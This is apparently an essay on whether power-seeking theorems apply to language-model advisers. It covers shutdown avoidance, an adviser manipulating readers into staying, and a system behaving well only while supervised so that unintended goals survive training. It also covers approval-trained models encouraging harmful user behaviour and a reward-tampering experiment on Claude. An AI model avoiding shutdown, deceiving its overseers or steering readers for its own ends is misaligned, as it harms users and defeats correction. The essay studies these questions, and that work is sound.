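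"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that learning algorithms become more useful partly by becoming more retargetable, since a good algorithm can train a system for many different tasks. The 2022 paper considers it safe to train an agent for a task because agents at the time could not learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. On this view, the tendency to seek power grows with a system's skill.

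### Redirecting the words or redirecting the reader

Turner and Tadepalli take their examples from games, but the definition can also be applied to an answering model, with its prompt as the parameter. Suppose each prompt ranks silence, "pruned" and "sprayed" from best to worst, which gives six possible prompts. If the model always gives the top-ranked reply, four of the six prompts lead it to keep the reader.

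Now suppose training has given the model a habit of sending people to a professional, after which they don't come back. The model follows the prompt with probability p and its habit otherwise. Four prompts still make keeping the reader more likely than losing the reader if p is 0.6, but none does if p is 0.4. Random mistakes left the majority in place in the earlier example, but a strong habit can remove it. A habit of ending every answer with a new question would instead keep readers under every prompt, for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

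Prompts can easily redirect a model's words. A model told to answer in French, for example, usually does. But readers who understand both languages do the same things after French advice as after English advice, so this shows only that the model is retargetable over texts. To be retargetable over what readers do, a model must also find words that would produce each result, and readers must respond to them. Finding the words is a matter of skill, like finding the way out of the first room. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments do not settle whether readers would respond in each direction, because they tested only one direction on each issue.

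The same question applies to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If developers score answers against a reference text, changing the text changes what the model writes, but if they score answers by what readers do next, changing the score might also change what readers do. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, training on simulated users' ratings taught a model to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who rewarded it. One test of retargetability would be to reverse the ratings and see whether the same method produced a model that talked those users out of that behaviour. I think it probably would, since the method uses only the ratings, but one run in one direction doesn't establish that.

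Turner and Tadepalli prove a result about learning by trial and error. Their learner tries single actions, estimates the reward of each, and settles on the best. With five possible actions, four swaps redirect it away from any one of them. Training a language model on single answers has this form, with texts as the actions. Unlike their learner, though, the model can't try every action, so it has to guess the value of most answers from the few it has tried. How it makes those guesses may matter more than the number of swaps.

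### Goals that fit the training data

The second condition in the definition requires each new setting to be one the procedure could have. Training makes this condition harder to meet, because it rules out goals that would have led to bad scores. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether there is still a majority among the remaining goals.

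"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that an agent learns a goal in training. It treats this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in training were optimal. One example is the video game CoinRun, where developers reward an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training data. When researchers moved the coin in later tests, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Similarly, if the raters who trained an adviser had never been wrong, "tell the reader the truth" and "tell the reader what raters believe" would both fit its training data.

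In what they call the shutdown setting, the agent reaches a situation that never came up in training. One action leads for certain to a terminal state, which is also new, and the other actions lead elsewhere. The proof goes as follows:

1. Training never visited these states, so their rewards had no effect on what the agent did there. Swapping them gives another goal that fits the training data equally well.
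2. The agent receives the terminal state's reward only once. It can return again and again to a recurrent state, meaning a state that some policy is certain to revisit.
3. Suppose shutdown is optimal, and the agent cares enough about the future for its visits to the recurrent state to add up to more than one after discounting. The terminal state must then have the higher reward.
4. After a swap, the recurrent state has that higher reward and yields it more than once, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

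If there are n such recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit. In the example of the reader who wants to close an account, the four subscription plans are recurrent states that the adviser reaches at its second step. The discounted visits to a plan add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 if γ is above 0.5. In that case, the adviser would favour keeping the reader under at least four-fifths of the goals in every orbit, if the example met all the other assumptions.

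That is stronger than what the original theorems gave for the account example, where closing beat keeping the reader in some orbits at γ = 0.5 and no theorem applied at γ = 0.9. The difference comes from the second step of the proof. In Turner and colleagues' model, the terminal state goes on paying its reward forever. In Krakovna and Kramar's it pays once, and they also assume that no reward is negative. The following shares are for the simplest possible case, with γ = 0.9, independent uniform rewards and a single lasting condition that the adviser can reach at once by keeping the reader:

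| When the reward for losing the reader counts | Range of rewards | Share that favours keeping the reader |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Once | 0 to 1 | 95% |
| Once | −1 to 1 | 50% |

Staying on has the higher total reward in the second row because ten small positive rewards usually add up to more than one large one. If rewards can be negative, staying on can also mean ten small losses. Suppose losing the reader gives a reward of −0.1 once and keeping the reader gives −0.5 at every step. Losing the reader is better. It is still better if the two rewards are swapped, because a single −0.5 is a smaller loss than ten steps of −0.1. The fourth step of the proof therefore fails. For a chat model, whether that step fails depends on whether another turn of conversation can lower the score, as it can when developers subtract a penalty for the reader's time.

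Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them. They assume that states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, and the agent is far-sighted. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training, and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation.

### When shutdown means that a reader leaves

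If a reader's departure counts as shutdown, two of the theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If the state is the transcript, nearly every conversation is new, as the proof requires. But a transcript only gets longer, so the system never returns to an earlier one. This means there are no recurrent states, so n is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Suppose instead that the state is the reader's condition. A satisfied reader can return with another question any number of times, so recurrent states are easy to find. But training on whole conversations already includes satisfied, puzzled and impatient readers, so for any system trained that way, the new situation leads back to states that occurred in training.

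Such training also includes readers who leave. If it has fixed the reward for a reader's leaving, a swap that changes that reward may produce a goal that doesn't fit the training data. Suppose the fixed reward is 0.9, and a new situation offers four lasting conditions with rewards drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If the reward for leaving counts at every step and the system is very far-sighted, keeping the reader is better only when at least one of the four rewards is higher than 0.9. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If training had left the reward for leaving open as well, the probability would be 80 per cent. Developers could therefore weaken the tendency to keep readers by including conversations in which the adviser does best by letting the reader go.

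The best defense of the theorem is that many models get most of their feedback on single answers. That training never covers the moment when a reader leaves, so it does not determine what value the model places on that moment. Some situations after release may also be new in every respect that matters, for example if a government starts to consult a system trained on home gardeners about an epidemic. Krakovna and Kramar's argument could apply there if the system had learned a goal that extends beyond its next answer. Training on single answers does not encourage such a goal, though it may not rule one out.

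### What reward does to a model

Since 2022, Turner has argued that trained systems do not, in general, try to obtain reward. Krakovna and Kramar cite this argument as a reason the power-seeking theorems don't immediately apply to trained agents, and Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge it in a footnote.

Turner begins with the usual training algorithms. When an answer gets a high reward, the algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever led to the answer becomes more likely in similar situations. Reward helps cause this change, but the calculation doesn't require the model to represent reward as a goal. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and picking up rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then it has become a system that picks up rubbish, and pressing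 the button wouldn't put any rubbish in the bin.

So if an adviser is trained on readers' approval, we can't infer its goal from the approval score. Training might strengthen a tendency to give careful advice, a tendency to flatter, or both, depending on which produced the answers readers liked. Either way, the adviser can do harm without caring about the score. Turner distinguishes a system that seeks the reward signal for its own sake from one that finds unintended ways to do well at a task, and he thinks most of what people call "reward hacking" in language models is the second.

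One objection is that training could produce a model that itself searches for whatever gets a high reward, even though the training algorithm contains no such search. Turner has also withdrawn the part of his original case which held that a system couldn't come to seek reward early in training because it would have no concept of reward yet. A language model has already read about reward before this kind of training starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to become a model's main aim unless something specific causes it.

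Turner also changed his mind about his own theorems. In an early online exchange, another researcher told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. The critic pointed out that nobody knows the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but anyone can say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, won't take over the world. Turner replied that optimal behaviour was the simpler problem and the right one to solve first. He later added a note agreeing with the critic. He wrote that the theorems are still interesting as results about utilities inside a system, defined over the concepts it plans with, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function.

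If he is right, many of the questions that decided the matter for an optimal adviser have to be asked again about the inside of the model. A developer's score may depend only on the text, while the model has learned to plan in terms of what readers will do. The theorems would then apply to the readers' reactions, even though those reactions don't affect the score. Conversely, a model scored on a month of readers' behaviour may have learned a few phrases that work and make no plans at all. The length of time the score covers is evidence of how far ahead the model plans, but it doesn't settle the matter. This makes the theorems harder to use, since developers know how they score a model but can't easily find out whether it plans, or what its plans take into account.

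### From a useful step to a catastrophe

Thorstad grants much of the mathematics but questions its relevance to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. Bostrom's thesis claims that some things would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad distinguishes these claims from a third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents will pursue those things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

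He argues that the theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown and don't support the third claim. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people couldn't simply turn off a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that a system would try. Power in the theorems is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent could want for a goal such as saving whales.

Thorstad's other main objection is to the counting. In the eight-state example, he considers an agent that values *off* at 3, P and Q at 2 each, X and Y at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent prefers to be off. There are 1,680 ways to reassign these values among the eight states, and by average reward, *off* is strictly best in 321 of them, or 19 per cent. He argues that we learn little about this agent from the other 81 per cent unless it could easily have ended up with one of those sets of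 values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of swaps that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

This objection is stronger for a trained model than for an abstract agent, because a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing and from people's ratings does not have randomly chosen values. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection by counting only goals that fit the training data, but they still assume that the model's goal is chosen at random from that set. Training methods may well favour some of these goals over others, such as simpler ones, and nobody has shown that the favoured goals divide between power-seeking and non-power-seeking in the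 same way as the goals in the orbits.

In reply, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce the wrong goals. Suppose a system has a far-reaching goal that its developers didn't intend, and it expects them to penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well during training to avoid the penalty. This earns a high reward, which strengthens the goal that motivated the good behaviour. The goals that survive training would then be biased towards ones the developers didn't intend, rather than being a random sample. The argument assumes the system already has such a goal and can predict when people are supervising it, so it better explains how a dangerous goal might persist than how one would arise.

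Thorstad's gap is wider for answer-only systems. Even if most goals would lead an adviser to keep its reader, a catastrophe would also require readers who control something important, act on the advice, and continue to do so as the consequences become visible. But Thorstad's conclusion concerns only catastrophes, so it doesn't cover smaller harms such as a bank run started by a forecast.

Thorstad also doubts that language models will cause disaster by misunderstanding instructions, because they understand human values too well. But a model can understand what is good for a reader and still learn to write something else, as Williams and colleagues' safety-trained model did when it was rewarded for approval.

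### When options can't be ranked by power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of what Thorstad attacks. But it also proves that no ranking of all situations by power correctly predicts, for every pair, which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

The proof compares two kinds of influence, which an example with an adviser can illustrate. A reader is choosing among four treatments for a tree. The adviser can present itself as a critic, in which case it can rule out any one treatment and the reader picks among the other three at random. Or it can present itself as an enthusiast, in which case it can raise the probability of any one treatment to 1/2 and leave each of the others at 1/6. The table gives the best expected utility in each role for two sorts of goal:

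| Utilities of the four treatments | Critic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An adviser that is easy to please, as in the first row, mainly needs to prevent the one bad result, so it does better as a critic. An adviser that is hard to please does better as an enthusiast. The share of advisers that would choose each role depends on how many are easy to please, and a count that treats all outcomes alike doesn't determine that number. If utilities are independent and uniform, each role is better half the time, since the critic does better exactly when the sum of the two middle utilities exceeds the sum of the highest and the lowest.

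An AI adviser must often choose between answers like a cautious one, which may keep a reader's trust for years but change little today, and a bold one, which may change a lot today but lose that trust. Neither gives the adviser more power in a sense that would let us predict its choice without knowing its goal.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better, whatever its goal, and may accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Tarsney shows that the appeal of power declines only gradually as it falls short of absolute, so the theory can still make some predictions about agents that come close to absolute power. He expects it to predict much less about agents in a world with many competing powers, like the present one.

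For answer-only systems, this tends to make the theory more reliable when the stakes are low. An adviser whose reader does whatever it recommends has nearly absolute power over the reader's apple tree, so if its goal concerns only the tree, the theory predicts quite well that it will keep the reader. Over the affairs of a country, an adviser competes with other advisers, newspapers, officials and the habits of its readers, so the theory predicts little. Its predictions could become reliable when the stakes are high if a great many people, or a few with great authority, began to follow one system's advice without checking it.

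Tarsney replies to those who find this reassuring that precise odds may not matter much, since even a 50-50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is fair for the agents he has in mind, but it doesn't raise the odds for a system whose readers can ignore it. He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Similarly, a reader who takes advice but remains free to refuse it loses power only if refusing becomes harder.

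### Testing a system that can only write

Tests on language models could settle some questions the theorems leave open, but what a test can show depends on the model's access to tools. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its language model Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as evidence that trained models don't seek reward for its own sake. But a model needs access to the code to change it, so neither the low rate of tampering nor the few cases that occurred show what an answer-only system would write to its readers. The same is true of any test in which a model copies files, sends messages or disables a shutdown program.

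Thorstad describes a small, informal, text-only test. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. He also asked about a game that rewards players for opening chests, and it rejected collecting keys and leaving the chests shut, a mistake that much simpler agents have made.

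These answers show that the model could recognise a bad plan described to it. They are weaker evidence about how it would act with a reader, because nothing depended on the reader's response. A closer test would have the model advise people, or simulated people, who can act on the answer or leave.

In such a test, researchers could give a model the same conversations under different goals, some achievable only if the reader stays and others achievable just as well if the reader leaves. If the model discourages readers from leaving only under the first kind of goal, it is choosing its words for their effect on later turns. If it does so under every goal, the behaviour is probably a habit. Researchers could then change the target, for example from getting readers to prune to getting them to spray, and check whether the readers' behaviour changes along with the text. That would directly measure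 retargetability over outcomes, without assuming that the model is optimal or that anyone knows what it values.
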